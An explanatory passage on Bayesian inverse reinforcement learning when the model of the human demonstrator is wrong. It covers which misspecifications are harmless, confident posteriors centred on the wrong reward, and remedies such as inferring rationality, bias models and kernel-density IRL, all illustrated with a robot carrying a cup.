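Inference is still possible under this argument, but it needs some assumption about how people plan that comes from outside the data. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, for example, assume that β is positive, which means that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. If β could be negative, the robot's observer could reverse the signs of β and both weights without changing the probability of any trip. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and suggest that people must share some of them, because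 people often agree about what others want.

### Which wrong models are harmless

For an observer with unlimited data, Skalse and Abate work out which assumptions about the person can be wrong without doing much damage. Their weaker standard is that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking |
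|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | No guarantee even if the model is right |
| Softmax over Q* | Any in which the person sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

(Maximum causal entropy assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.)

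The softmax model is thus much safer than strict optimality, but its condition still excludes people who make the same mistake most of the time, such as someone who usually puts off a job they would rather have finished. The guarantees also apply only to the environment in which the observer watched the person. If the discount factor or transition probabilities change, none of the models can guarantee the right policy, even one that describes the person perfectly.

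None of them tolerates a wrong discount factor in general, either. Suppose someone loses 1 for each step of waiting and 3.6 when the cup spills, and has a discount factor of 0.5. They go carefully, as they would for any spill penalty above 2.5. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 concludes that the penalty is at least 4.5, which excludes the true value of 3.6. The same theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, for example when the observer misjudges how often rushing causes a spill.

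Those results treat a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between rewards and concludes that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. In the robot example, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and w₁ = −1, the inferred w₂ is about −30 if the person goes carefully 99 per cent of the time, and about −42 if they do so 99.9 per cent of the time.

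### A posterior that narrows in the wrong place

A wrong model can also make the observer confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a person has weights (−1, −5) and β = 6, and goes carefully on 75 per cent of their trips with the unlidded cup. The observer fixes w₁ at −1 to set the scale, gives w₂ a wide uniform prior, and assumes β = 1, so they expect more errors than the person makes. Under those assumptions, the w₂ that produces 75 per cent is −10 instead of the true −5.

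After 100 trips, the posterior for w₂ is centred near −10 with a standard deviation of about 1.3. After 10,000 trips, the centre is still near −10 but the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the true value of −5 is almost 40 standard deviations away. The sampler could still pass every convergence check.

The error does not change the decision in the original kitchen, because both values of w₂ make going carefully the better choice. With the lid on, a person with weights (−1, −5) would rather rush, but the robot becomes more certain of the opposite as it gets more data. The posterior probability that the person would rather go carefully is about 80 per cent after 100 trips and above 99.9 per cent after 10,000.

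Calibration tests usually can't detect whether real people depart from the softmax rule, because the tests simulate the demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 test of ValueWalk's intervals, for example, used simulated demonstrations, so it is good evidence about the sampler but not about how real people choose. Accurate predictions of familiar behaviour are also weak evidence about the reward. In another 2026 experiment, a sampler sorted every trajectory into the right group even though its reward weights were no better than guesses.

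### Better models and better evidence

One remedy is to infer β along with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did. In the unlidded kitchen this would at least widen the posterior, because a person with w₂ = −5 and β = 6 behaves exactly like one with w₂ = −10 and β = 1. Further trips of the same kind can't separate them, but with the lidded cup the first person would go carefully about 10 per cent of the time and the second about 52 per cent. If the observer sees ten trips with the lidded cup and one is careful, the evidence favours the first person by about 57 to 1.

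The observer can get this kind of contrast without a new cup by asking comparison questions, such as how many seconds the person would wait to avoid a spill. But answers are also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how people answer. Inferring β accounts only for random errors and can't correct for a person who always misjudges the same risk.

The observer can account for systematic errors by building particular biases into the likelihood. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts. Evans and colleagues, for example, model people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its value. They would choose 10 now over 15 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 7.5 to them. If both rewards were five steps further away, they would choose the 15.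 A standard model with a constant discount factor has to treat one of those choices as an error.

Singh and colleagues similarly allow for people's attitudes to risk. Lawrence Chan and colleagues, also in the review, confirmed experimentally that wrong models of human bias can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and found that the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data, but ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

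Kernel density Bayesian IRL estimates the likelihood from examples of people whose rewards are already known. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, designed it for medicine and biology, where demonstrations of a new task may be scarce but data from related tasks exist. Each training example j consists of a state sⱼ, an action aⱼ and the known reward function Rⱼ behind it. The estimated likelihood is

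P(s, a | R) ≈ Σⱼ K(d((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ))/h) K′(d′(R, Rⱼ)/h′) / Σⱼ K′(d′(R, Rⱼ)/h′).

The method scores how well a candidate reward explains an action by using what people with similar rewards did in similar situations. The kernels K and K′ are bell-shaped weights that fall as the distances d and d′ grow. The bandwidths h and h′ set how similar the situations and rewards have to be. If h′ is too large, the method pools people who want different things.

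This would help with the cup. Suppose earlier records show that people with weights (−1, −5) go carefully on 75 per cent of trips, and people with weights (−1, −10) on nearly all of them. A new person who goes carefully on 75 per cent of trips resembles the first group, so the observer reaches the right answer without choosing β. The sampler also avoids computing Q* at every step. Mandyam and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and note that Gibbs sampling would work too.

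They prove that the posterior concentrates on the rewards equivalent to the true one as data accumulate, which they describe as the first such guarantee for Bayesian IRL. They tested the method on gridworlds and on a task of managing patients with sepsis, and report that its posterior concentrated with fewer demonstrations than existing methods needed, especially when there were few demonstrations of the new task. Faster concentration is useful only if the posterior concentrates around the right reward, which requires the new demonstrator to behave as the earlier ones would have with the same goals.

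The method also needs a source for the known rewards. For hospitals, Mandyam and colleagues suggest the treatment goals that clinicians write in patients' records. If these notes give only the medical goal, but a shortage of beds also influenced the decisions, the method will learn to treat behaviour caused by the shortage as evidence of the medical goal.
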